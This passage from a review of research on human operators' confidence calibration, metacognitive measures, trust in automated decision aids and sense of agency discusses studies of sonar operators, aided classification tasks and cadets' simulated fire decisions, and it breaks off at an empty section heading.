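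In theory, a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not change the area, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes as a key advantage over simple correlations. For example, subtracting 10 points from all the colleague's ratings would leave their order, and therefore the area, unchanged. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that this advantage is weaker in practice. When he recoded real ratings to lean towards the top of the scale, the area rose by a medium-sized amount. One possible reason is that recoding onto a few steps merges some ratings and keeps others apart.

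A larger problem is that the area grows when the task gets easier. When the evidence is strong, an error usually comes from an unusually weak or misleading signal, so it tends to feel different from a correct answer. If some operators worked on clear images and others on blurred ones, comparing their areas would confuse image quality with self-knowledge.

Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. Signal detection theory predicts the confidence curve of an ideal person who bases the rating on all the evidence behind the decision. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity such a person would need to produce the curve the researcher observed. It is in the same units as d′, so the researcher can divide it by d′. The operator in the example fires on 84% of threats and 12% of non-threats, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. If the ratings had a meta-d′ of 1.5, the ratio would be about 0.7.

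Fleming and Lau would read this as 30% of the evidence being lost between the decision and the rating. Rahnev advises against assuming so, because other things, such as mixing easy and hard items, also change the ratio. The standard calculation also assumes one cutoff for deciding, but an operator who uses the aid well has two. Fitting the decisions made under each cutoff separately would solve this but leave fewer decisions in each fit.

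Rahnev tested 17 measures of discrimination on data from six experiments in which people made two-choice judgements about images. All of them had faults. Both the area and meta-d′ rose steeply on easier items, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell slightly. He recommends using the ratio by default, along with at least one other measure.

### How many decisions are enough?

With 60 shots, the share correct is uncertain. The 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, is approximately

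70% ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) = 70% ± 12 points.

The operator's true share correct after firing could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. The stated confidence of 85% lies outside that range, so the overconfidence is probably real, but its size could be 5 points or 25. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 320 shots. An operator who fires on 30% of contacts would need almost 1,100 contacts to take that many shots.

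For the 140 holds, the interval is about 89% to 97%, which also excludes 85%. Over all 200 decisions, the margin is nearly 5 points either way, so the 2 points of underconfidence could easily be chance. Only the split by decision gives reliable findings in this example.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a band around the diagonal of a calibration plot to show how far a perfectly calibrated person's points would stray by luck. To produce the band, a computer assumes the ratings are correct, simulates the outcomes many times and records the spread. If 85% were the right rating for each of the 60 shots, the operator would usually get between 46 and 56 right, so getting only 42 right falls outside the band.

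Luck also inflates the calibration error in the Brier score, because squaring stops deviations in opposite directions from cancelling out. If the colleague's ratings were exactly right, the calibration error over 200 decisions would still average about 0.0025. The actual figure of 0.0013 is smaller, so it is not a sign of poor calibration. The two errors rated at 100% are a sign of it, because someone who is certain should never be wrong, though the colleague may have meant 97% and rounded up.

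Measures of discrimination need even more data, since they depend on the number of errors. The colleague made 26 errors, and the 95% interval around the area of 0.71 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.81. Rahnev recommends at least 100 decisions per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. He calculated each measure twice for the same people, once from odd-numbered trials and once from even-numbered ones. The two results correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. A 60-shot session is therefore too short to measure how well one operator picks out bad shots.

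Results from different days agree less well. Only one data set allowed the comparison. It tested 70 people on six days, and even with 400 trials a day, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ had a reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect. One day's score is therefore a poor basis for a commander to choose between two operators.

### Noise that looks like overconfidence

People use confidence scales inconsistently. An operator may give 80% to one contact and 90% to another while feeling equally sure of both. This inconsistency can bend a calibration curve even if the operator is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

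Suppose an operator really believes the chance of being right is 70% for half the contacts and 90% for the other half, and is right exactly that often. The rating the operator gives is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

| Stated confidence | Where the ratings came from | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Judgements of 70% | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | Equal numbers of both | 80% | 0 |
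| 100% | Judgements of 90% | 90% | +10 points |

The curve shows underconfidence at the bottom of the scale and overconfidence at the top, but the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct is zero. A paper that reported only that operators were wrong 10% of the time when they were certain would describe the ratings accurately but mislead readers about the operators' judgement. The hard-easy effect can also arise partly in this way.

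A supervisor who acts on the ratings still has to allow for the errors, whatever their cause, since one in ten of the "certain" decisions was wrong. A researcher who wants to explain or correct the errors needs to know the cause. The researcher can estimate how inconsistent operators are by showing them some contacts twice, far enough apart that they don't recognise the repeats. The next step is to simulate an unbiased operator who is equally inconsistent and compare the simulated curve with the real one.

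Noise can also shift the average near the top of the scale. An operator who means to report 96% after a hold can err upwards by at most 4 points but downwards by much more, and so may look underconfident about holds.

### Combining several operators

Pooling the decisions of several operators gives narrower intervals but can hide how far each operator's confidence is from their accuracy. If one operator states 95%, another states 75%, and both are right 85% of the time, their pooled ratings match their pooled accuracy exactly, even though each is off by 10 points. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, an experiment with young decision-makers, describes a group curve that combined people who underestimated their scores with a larger number who overestimated them. Self-ratings and actual scores were practically unrelated across the sample.

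Pooling operators' ratings can also create discrimination that no individual operator has. Suppose operator A is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, while operator B is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Neither can tell their right decisions from their wrong ones, so each has an area of 0.5. If both make 100 decisions, the pooled area is 0.66. The pooled ratings can help someone choose between the operators, but not choose which of A's decisions to check.

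It is therefore safer to calculate each score per operator and then average the scores. When operators have made too few decisions for that, a hierarchical model such as the one in *HMeta-d* can estimate the group's ratio of meta-d′ to d′ while allowing it to vary between operators.

The interval also has to reflect the number of operators. Twenty operators with 60 shots each provide 1,200 shots, and treating these as independent gives a margin of 2.6 points around a 70% share correct. But if the operators' true shares vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin for operators in general is about 4.4 points.

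### When nobody learns what the contact was

In a simulator, the researcher knows what every contact was. In service, investigators may identify a target after a shot, but a contact that the operator left alone often disappears unidentified. Scoring only the shots would show the example operator's 15 points of overconfidence but miss the 9 points of underconfidence on holds.

The outcomes that become known after a hold are seldom a fair sample, because a missed threat may reveal itself by attacking, while a harmless ship sails on. If all 8 missed threats became known but only half of the 132 harmless contacts did, holds would appear to be right 89% of the time instead of 94%, and the operator's underconfidence would appear to be 4 points instead of 9.

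When some outcomes are missing, investigators can report the lowest and highest possible share correct. If they identify 100 of the 140 contacts and find that 94 of those holds were right, the share correct for all holds lies between 67% (every unknown hold was wrong) and 96% (every unknown hold was right). This range is too wide to show whether a rating of 85% is too high or too low. Following up a random sample of holds gives a much better estimate. If investigators followed up only the holds the operator doubted, they would underestimate the share correct.

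### Tired operators searching the sea floor

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, collected confidence ratings from naval operators who search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. These operators have to rate their confidence in each detection as part of their job, and the ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise the object.

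The researchers recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in the task but excluded five because they could not confirm that these participants had stayed awake throughout, leaving 36 for analysis. The sonar images came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. Each session had five targets of the most important type and five of two other types. When participants spotted something, they drew a box around it, chose its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

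An aid drew dashed circles around objects that might be the main target, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Smith and colleagues do not disclose how often it made these errors, for security reasons, but its performance stayed the same throughout.

Each participant completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep, at 7:00, 18:00, around 0:30 and 7:00 the next morning. Half worked without the aid in the first session, and the other half worked without it in the second. Everyone had the aid in the last two sessions. Alertness, as scored by a wristband, fell from 83 before the first session to 58 before the last. Scores below 70 indicate impairment.

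While participants were rested, the aid made almost no difference. They found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it. The area under the confidence curve was 0.75 with the aid and 0.74 without it. Participants rejected 22% of the aid's correct circles and accepted 27% of its false ones, and neither rate changed reliably as they tired.

| With the aid | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
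|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence in false alarms, from 1 to 5 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time taken | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

Participants kept finding targets as they grew tired, but their confidence ratings became less useful for telling real detections from false ones. Confidence in hits hardly changed, while confidence in false alarms rose. There is moderate evidence that the area fell and that confidence in false alarms rose between the rested and final sessions. The data fit a change about five times as well as no change for the area, and about three times as well for confidence in false alarms.

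Correct rejections have no natural count in this task, as in a search for bombs along a road. Smith and colleagues counted one only when a participant correctly labelled one of the other target types or rejected a false circle. The denominator of the false-alarm rate is therefore small, so a rate of 82% does not mean that participants called 82% of harmless objects threats.

The fall in false alarms could also explain the rise in confidence. If tired participants stopped reporting their weakest suspicions, the remaining false alarms would have higher ratings on average, even if nobody's judgement had changed. The timing fits this only partly, because the false-alarm rate fell after midnight and then stayed level, while most of the rise in confidence came the next morning.

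The design also cannot show what part the aid played, because nobody worked without it when tired. It may have protected performance, harmed the ratings or done neither. Smith and colleagues think experience explains the steady detection better than the aid does, partly because they had seen similar results in an earlier study without an aid. The tired sessions always came last, so the effects of fatigue cannot be separated from those of practice, repeated use of the aid and perhaps a wish to finish.

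A participant who found 79% of five main targets had about four hits in a session, which is far too few to measure one person's discrimination. The average over 36 people is more stable, but the change from 0.75 to 0.70 needs replication.

Because participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, the ratings can't show whether they were over- or underconfident. Participants also rated only the objects they marked, so their confidence when they scrolled past a target is unknown. A percentage scale, with occasional questions about stretches where participants had marked nothing, would have let the researchers score confidence both when participants marked an object and when they didn't.

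## Comparing operators' confidence in themselves with their trust in the aid

Researchers sometimes treat an operator's confidence as a sign of how much the operator trusts the aid, on the reasoning that someone who is very sure of their own judgement will take little notice of the aid's. The idea goes back to Lee and Moray's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994). In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) restate it as a rule that people rely on an automated system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise do the task by hand.

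In this rule, self-confidence means how well people expect to perform without the aid. Stated confidence differs because it is about a decision that the operator usually made while they could see the aid's output.

The rule compares two expectations, so both must be in the same unit. An operator who expects to classify 165 of 200 contacts correctly alone, and expects the aid to classify 150 correctly, has more self-confidence than trust. But an operator who rates confidence at 4 out of 5 and trust at 3 out of 5 may not have more self-confidence than trust, because neither rating corresponds to a specific percentage of correct classifications.

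### An aid better than its users and an aid worse

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the rule on 80 students in Tel Aviv, who sorted faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. Working alone, the students had an average sensitivity of 1.79, which corresponds to about 81% correct. Half the students then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the others with one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone practised with feedback, but in the main blocks only half of each group learned after each decision whether they had been right.

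The students rated their confidence in their decisions after the unaided block and again after the aided block. They rated their trust in the aid after practising with it and at the end. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. The cue-following rows show how far, in standard deviations, students moved their cutoff in the direction the aid suggested.

| | Good aid, feedback | Good aid, no feedback | Poor aid, feedback | Poor aid, no feedback |
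|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in aided decisions | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Trust at the end | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Following "faulty" cues | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Following "intact" cues | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity with the aid | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

After the unaided block, self-confidence averaged 3.48. Trust in the poor aid averaged 2.53 after practice, so by the rule these students should have ignored it. They still followed it to some extent, and their sensitivity fell below its unaided level.

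Students would have had a sensitivity of 2.6 if they had copied the good aid every time. They reached 2.0 without feedback, which was not reliably better than working alone, and came close to 2.6 with feedback. Their trust in the good aid averaged 3.35, about the same as their self-confidence, so the rule makes no clear prediction here. The results with the poor aid are therefore a better test, and they went against the rule.

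Students who trusted the aid more after practice also followed its "intact" cues more (a correlation of 0.31) and had higher sensitivity with it (0.32). Self-confidence predicted neither. But these correlations cover all 80 students, and those with the good aid both trusted it more and followed it more. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference between the two aids would by itself produce correlations of roughly 0.25 and 0.31. The study therefore provides little evidence that trust drives reliance, or even that, among people with the same aid, those who trust it more also follow it more.

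Feedback raised the students' confidence in their aided decisions but not their trust in the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer write in the abstract that it raised trust too, but they report no such effect in the results section. The group with the good aid and feedback was both the most confident and the most accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that the confidence rating mixes the students' own ability with the aid's.

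Wiczorek and Meyer's own explanation is that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel they should contribute something themselves even when the aid is good, and take some notice of it even when it is poor. Wiczorek and Meyer cite an experiment in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice that novices gave them, while even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. The teammate explanation would account for both the neglect of the good aid and the use of the poor one, but they thought of it after seeing the results and did not test it.

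The rule describes a choice between working alone and handing the decision to the aid, but the students could mix the two on every trial. Dzindolet and co-workers made people choose one or the other in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002). As Du and colleagues describe the study, participants looked at 200 slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, helped by an automated or a human aid. They then said whether they wanted to rely on the aid for ten trials drawn at random from the 200. The half who had first learned how many errors the aid made rated it more favourably than the others did. Those who didn't know the total may have remembered the aid as worse than it was.

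Researchers can measure self-confidence and trust in the same unit by asking people to estimate their own errors and the aid's before they choose. Both estimates are counts out of 200, so researchers can compare them with each other and with the actual numbers.

### Splitting decisions by agreement with the aid

The operator in the example makes 174 correct decisions out of 200 and states 85% confidence after each one. Splitting the decisions by whether the operator agreed with the aid gives this result:

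| | Decisions | Right | Share correct | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the aid | 173 | 156 | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Overrides the aid | 27 | 18 | 67% | 85% | +18 points |
| All decisions | 200 | 174 | 87% | 85% | −2 points |

When the operator agrees with the aid, both are right or both are wrong. The 156 correct agreements would have been just as correct if the operator had followed the aid without looking at the contact. When the operator overrides the aid, exactly one of them is right. The operator corrected 18 of the aid's errors and spoiled 9 of its correct answers, which raised the total from the aid's 165 to 174. The general formula is

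decisions gained = overrides × (2 × share correct of overrides − 1) = 27 × (2 × 18/27 − 1) = 9.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

Average confidence is almost useless for measuring this contribution, because even accurate high confidence may reflect a good aid rather than good judgement. An operator who followed the aid on every contact could honestly state an average of 82.5%, only 2.5 points less than the operator in the example. If the aid were replaced with one that was right on 95% of contacts, the same operator could honestly state 95% without being any better at recognising threats.

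Confidence in overrides is the figure to check, because an override relies on the operator's judgement against the aid's evidence. The operator is overconfident by 18 points on these decisions. Comparing only fire and hold decisions would have hidden this, because the counts imply that 21 of the 27 overrides were decisions to hold fire after an alarm. The other 119 holds agreed with the aid when it gave no alarm, and across all holds the operator looked underconfident by 9 points.

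With only 27 overrides, the 95% interval for the share that were correct runs from about 48% to 81%. The stated 85% lies outside this interval, so the overconfidence is probably real. But the interval includes 50%, so the data can't quite rule out that the overrides did no good. Operators also tend to override the aid on difficult contacts, where their evidence conflicts with the aid's, so the 67% doesn't estimate how often they would be right without it.

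### The best possible use of the aid

Whether 9 extra correct decisions is a good result depends on how many were possible. Suppose the operator has a sensitivity of 1.5 without the aid, evidence independent of the aid's, and equal concern about both kinds of error. Over the 200 contacts, different ways of using the aid would give these results on average:

| How the operator uses the aid | Decisions right |
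|---|---|
| Ignores it | 165 |
| Follows it every time | 165 |
| Accepts its silences but ignores its alarms | 171 |
| Uses one cutoff after an alarm and another after silence | 179 |

An operator who knew the first two figures would have exactly as much trust in the aid as confidence in themselves, so the confidence-against-trust rule would give no reason to prefer either source. But combining the two sources gives 14 more correct decisions than relying on one alone. If this sensitivity is right, the operator in the example achieved 9 of those 14.

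The last row uses the two cutoffs that follow from the aid's record, likelihood ratios of 0.67 after an alarm and 24 after silence. An operator using these cutoffs would override about 27 alarms but would hardly ever override the aid's silence. The operator in the example overrode six silences, which would be hard to justify unless a miss is much worse than a wrongful shot.

Robinson and Sorkin proposed this benchmark, the "contingent criterion model", in 1985. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to it. In three experiments, 108 people (after exclusions) judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. The aid gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each image whether their own answer was correct.

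Participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and 90% with it. Copying the aid would have given them 93%, and the best use of it would have given someone of their average ability about 95%. They moved their cutoffs in the direction of the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The shift was 0.54 standard deviations after one answer and 0.60 after the other, compared with an ideal of 1.19.

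Bartlett and McCarley also compared participants with a benchmark they call "best decides", in which either the operator or the aid, whichever is more sensitive, makes every decision. An operator who followed the confidence-against-trust rule with accurate trust and self-confidence would perform at this level. Participants' sensitivity was 0.29 below this benchmark and 0.69 below the best possible use of the aid. It was closest to what they would have achieved by accepting the aid's answer on a random 93% of trials and using their own on the rest, although their cutoffs did not fit that strategy.

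Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. People may move their cutoffs too little, or, when they disagree with the aid, they may each defer to it at their own rate, regardless of how sure they are on that trial. Bartlett and McCarley consider the first more plausible because the second requires people to differ enormously in how often they defer.

Confidence ratings could help show whether people move their cutoffs too little or defer to the aid at a fixed rate. If they move their cutoffs too little, they should override the aid mainly when they are very sure of their own evidence, whereas if they defer at a fixed rate, they should override it just as often when they are unsure. Researchers would need to collect the ratings before the aid gives its answer, because disagreeing with the aid could itself lower people's confidence.

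### Telling operators about the aid's errors

Information about an aid can change how people use it without changing how much they say they trust it. This happened in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues after people learned how often the detector was right when it gave no alarm. Average trust was higher for the more reliable detector (about 73 out of 100) than for the less reliable one (about 55).

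Knowing how often the alarms were right had no reliable effect on how people responded to them. With the less reliable detector, 54% of alarms were right. The group that knew this reported a threat without checking after 18% of alarms, compared with 32% and 33% in the other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also rated their confidence in doing the task without the detector, but Du and colleagues did not report the results for these ratings. The paper therefore does not show whether participants who were more confident in themselves checked more often.

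Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, varied the aid's false-alarm rate while keeping its accuracy at 83%. Seventy people from a Canadian university searched for mines in sonar images, half of which contained mines. In one of its two settings, the aid raised a false alarm on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised a false alarm on 24% of the mine-free images and missed 10% of the mines.

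Participants who heard the false-alarm rate beforehand trusted the aid more than those who did not, but were no more confident in their own ability. Trust was about the same in both of the aid's settings. Participants were less confident in themselves with the setting that gave many false alarms than in the second of two blocks without the aid.

People's confidence may have dropped because they noticed that they were doing slightly worse. Their sensitivity was also lower with that setting, and they got 82% of images right, compared with 84% without the aid. The drop therefore doesn't show that false alarms made people underrate themselves.

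The information participants received was also ambiguous. According to the script, they should expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the mine-free images only. Half the images contained mines, so the aid raised false alarms on 12% or 6% of all trials. Anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. A statement such as "79% of its alarms are right" would have avoided this and given participants the probability they needed when an alarm appeared.

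Some aids report how confident they are in each answer, but this has not consistently helped operators decide when to override them. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence, and people did no better than when it gave only its answer. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a study in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students accepted less advice when the system was only somewhat confident, so they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, with no overall gain. Showing students how the system had reached its recommendation improved their accuracy and raised their trust.

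### What misjudging oneself costs

People who misjudge their own ability benefit less from an aid. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and state the chance that the person in each was over 21. Of these participants, 493 saw an AI's estimate with half of the photographs, and the other 239 saw no estimates. Everyone judged at least 80 photographs without the AI, so the researchers could compare each person's confidence with their accuracy on those photographs.

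Working alone, people were right about 65% of the time and overconfident by 10.6 points on average. The AI's estimates raised their accuracy by 6.9 points. The researchers' statistical model gives the following gains for people who are one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy:

| | Judges own accuracy well | Judges own accuracy badly |
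|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

More confident people lost accuracy mainly on photographs where the AI was right, while less confident people lost it mainly on photographs where the AI was wrong. Of the participants who saw the AI's estimates, 68% did worse than they would have by copying those estimates.

Miscalibration also limited how much the AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers. People at the 75th percentile of accuracy were 5.8 points ahead of those at the 25th without AI, and 3.9 points ahead with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would shrink to 2.3 points if everyone judged their own accuracy perfectly, because the people with the most to gain from the AI were also among the worst at judging themselves.

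That estimate is projected from the model, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers could randomly assign the AI but not self-knowledge, and people who judge themselves well may differ from others in ways that also help them use advice. Controlling for scores on a reasoning test made little difference to the result. Professional training may not be enough to prevent such losses. Caplin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and co-workers in which an AI more accurate than about three-quarters of the participating radiologists failed to improve their performance, because they combined its predictions badly with their own.

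### Three ways to correct self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways of bringing people's self-confidence closer to their accuracy. In one experiment, 241 people read short profiles and predicted, without help from an AI, whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. A control group received no correction.

| Method | What participants did | Effect on calibration error |
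|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Reduced |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each prediction | No significant change |
| Feedback | Made 20 extra predictions beforehand, saw the right answers and whether they had been over- or underconfident, then studied their own calibration curve | Reduced |

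All three groups also predicted more accurately than the control group. Considering the opposite was the most mentally demanding method, which would make it hard to use when an operator has only seconds to decide. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the opposite and feedback groups did. Operators' own ratings of their calibration therefore can't replace measuring it.

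Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method with 117 people. They had help from an AI that was right in 75% of cases and showed how confident it was. People who had gone through the feedback session were less likely to give a wrong final answer when the AI was right, but the session made no significant difference when the AI was wrong.

This looks like a better use of advice, but practice could also explain it. The feedback group's first answers, before they saw the AI's, were already more accurate than the control group's. A person whose first answers are better will end up wrong less often however they treat the AI. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the groups' final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. A fairer comparison would give the control group the same 20 practice cases with the right answers, but no information about their confidence.

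The calibration error can show that one method works better than another, but not how far any person's confidence was from their accuracy. The researchers calculated it by sorting each person's 20 ratings into groups and averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. If the ratings were spread evenly over five groups, even a perfectly calibrated person would have an average error of about 16 points by chance.

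People in the feedback group were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but led to more errors when the AI was confident and wrong or hesitant and right. The aid in the example only alarms or stays silent, so operators trained this way would have to compare their own confidence with the 60% for alarms and the 96% for silences.

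### Inferring trust from confidence

Stated confidence does imply something about the aid on a single contact. An operator who fires after an alarm and states 85% must think that this alarm has an 85% chance of being right. An operator who overrides the alarm and states 85% must give it only 15%. Averaging over all the operator's decisions gives an implied estimate of how often the aid was right:

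(173 × 85% + 27 × 15%) / 200 = 76%.

The aid was right 82.5% of the time, about 7 points more than the operator's ratings imply, although nobody asked the operator about the aid directly. The calculation requires percentage ratings that are consistent with one another and a record of which decisions were overrides.

Ratings from before and after the aid's output allow a similar inference. If an operator's rating rises from 60% to 75% after an alarm, the odds have doubled. Doubling the odds from the base rate of 25% gives 40%, so the operator is treating the alarm as if only 40% of alarms were real, when 60% are. But operators may also discount an alarm because they think its evidence overlaps with their own, which would be reasonable however reliable the aid is.

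Neither calculation shows how well the operator expects the aid to perform in future. An operator may blame fog for the aid's poor performance today and still expect it to do well tomorrow. Average confidence is even less informative when it is not split by whether the operator agreed with the aid, because a confident operator may be following a trusted aid or overriding a distrusted one. A change in confidence also cannot be used to infer a change in trust, or the reverse. Feedback raised confidence but not trust in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, while announcing the false-alarm rate raised only trust in Knocton and colleagues' experiment.

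A study that makes claims about trust therefore has to ask about it. These questions would put trust and self-confidence in the same unit:

To compare operators' confidence in themselves with their trust in the aid, researchers can ask them three questions: "If the aid raised 100 alarms, how many would be real threats?", "If the aid raised no alarm on 100 contacts, how many would be harmless?" and "If you classified 100 contacts without the aid, how many would you get right?"

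In the example, the correct answers to the questions about the aid are 60 and 96. The answer about unaided performance can be checked only if the operator classifies some contacts with the aid switched off. Asking all three questions before and after a session would show whether experience had changed the operator's view of the aid, themselves, or both.

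## Finding out whether operators feel, and have, control

Operators' estimates of their own accuracy and the aid's don't show whether the decision to fire felt like their own. Psychologists call that feeling the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers either ask people about it directly or infer it from how much time people think passed between an action and its effect. Neither method measures how much the operator influenced the result, so researchers need the record of decisions for that.

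### Asking operators directly

Asking operators directly about their sense of control takes seconds, but studies word the question differently. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked people how strongly they felt they had caused an aircraft's manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked how far people felt in control of inflating a simulated balloon, from 1 to 7. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, asked military cadets how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. An operator who copies the aid on every contact could reasonably rate their part in causing the result low and their responsibility high, since whoever authorises a shot is accountable for it.

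Ratings can also follow what people are told about their role. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people acted together with a computer and judged that they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them they had. Soldiers have another reason to adjust their answers, because the army expects them to take responsibility.

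### Inferring agency from time

When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was, but they tend to judge it as longer if the movement is involuntary. Psychologists call the shortening intentional binding, or temporal binding, and many treat it as a sign of agency that people cannot easily fake.

In the original method, people watch a fast clock and report where its hand stood at each event, which is hard to do while also watching a radar screen. In studies with complex displays, operators therefore estimate the time between a keypress and the tone that follows. If the tone comes after 500 milliseconds and the operator estimates 350, the binding is 150 milliseconds. Some people underestimate every short interval, so only differences between conditions can be evidence about agency. The sign also needs checking, because researchers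 subtract in different orders. Salatino and colleagues subtract the estimate from the true interval, so a larger number means more binding. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, subtract the true interval from the estimate, so a more negative number means more binding.

Researchers disagree about what binding measures. In another of Obhi and Hall's experiments, two people acted together to produce a tone. Only the person who started the action claimed to have caused the tone, but both showed binding. Obhi and Hall suggest that the pair formed a shared "we" identity. The result could equally mean that people can show binding without believing they caused the effect.

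### An autopilot, moving dots and a simulated battlefield

Berberian and colleagues had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the computer took over one more of these steps, starting with the choice of heading and ending with the button press. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay.

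With each step of automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings of having caused the manoeuvre fell. The within-person correlation between the two measures averaged −0.84 across the four levels. This is weaker evidence for binding than its size suggests, because any two quantities that change steadily over four steps will correlate strongly, whatever causes the changes. The last step is also hard to interpret, because participants no longer pressed anything and instead estimated the gap between a green light and the message. The first three levels make a better comparison, because the button press was the same and only the work before it differed.

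More help does not always weaken the sense of agency. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), people avoided obstacles by either choosing a direction themselves or taking the one the system had chosen. In some conditions the system also explained its choice, but only by displaying how confident it was. With assistance, people felt a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in their decisions and performed better.

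Vantrepotte and colleagues followed this up by varying how often the system was right. They analysed data from 34 people, who saw a cloud of dots drift left or right and pressed a key to avoid it. Participants chose the key on some trials and had to press the one the system picked on others. After each keypress, they estimated the delay before a sound. They also rated from 1 to 8 how likely it was that they had avoided the cloud, or that the system had when it picked the key.

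Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, at −159 milliseconds, and weakest with the most reliable, at −127. This difference came from the trials on which the system showed its confidence. But participants' own confidence rose from 5.40 with the least reliable system to 5.89 with the most reliable. Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that binding and confidence measure different things. They think people put more effort into the task when the system is poor, and that binding reflects this effort. They did not measure effort directly or ask participants how much control they felt.

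They found that when the system did not show its confidence, binding was stronger on trials where the system imposed the choice (−156 milliseconds) than on trials where participants chose freely (−121 milliseconds). This result is hard to reconcile with treating binding as a measure of control.

Salatino and colleagues used the task closest to the decision to fire or hold fire, testing 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. A grid showed the positions of allied groups and, on two-thirds of trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy, but on the morally hard trials 10, 20 or 30 allies were close enough that they might die too. For example, if 20 allies were in the second ring of cells around the enemy, an attack had a 40% chance of killing each of them, so it would kill eight on average.

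Cadets worked through three blocks. In one, the display only marked the danger zone around the enemy. In another, it also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. In the third, it recommended whether to attack, based on which choice would result in fewer allied deaths.

| | Danger zone only | Risk scale added | Recommendation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 | 84 | 72 | 59 |
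| Choices with the lowest expected losses | 94% | 93% | 96% |

Felt responsibility dropped by 25 points between the first and last columns, while the choices hardly changed. Before the system recommended anything, 94% of the cadets' choices already matched what it would have recommended. Support had no reliable effect on binding. Binding was weaker on the morally hard trials, at 119 milliseconds, than on trials with no enemy or no risk to allies, at about 146 milliseconds.

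A later study from the same research programme, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), had cadets work without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced what they did in the morally hard trials, and they felt less responsible when working with either AI. This time, the implicit measure of agency was higher in the morally hard trials.

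### Why the results conflict

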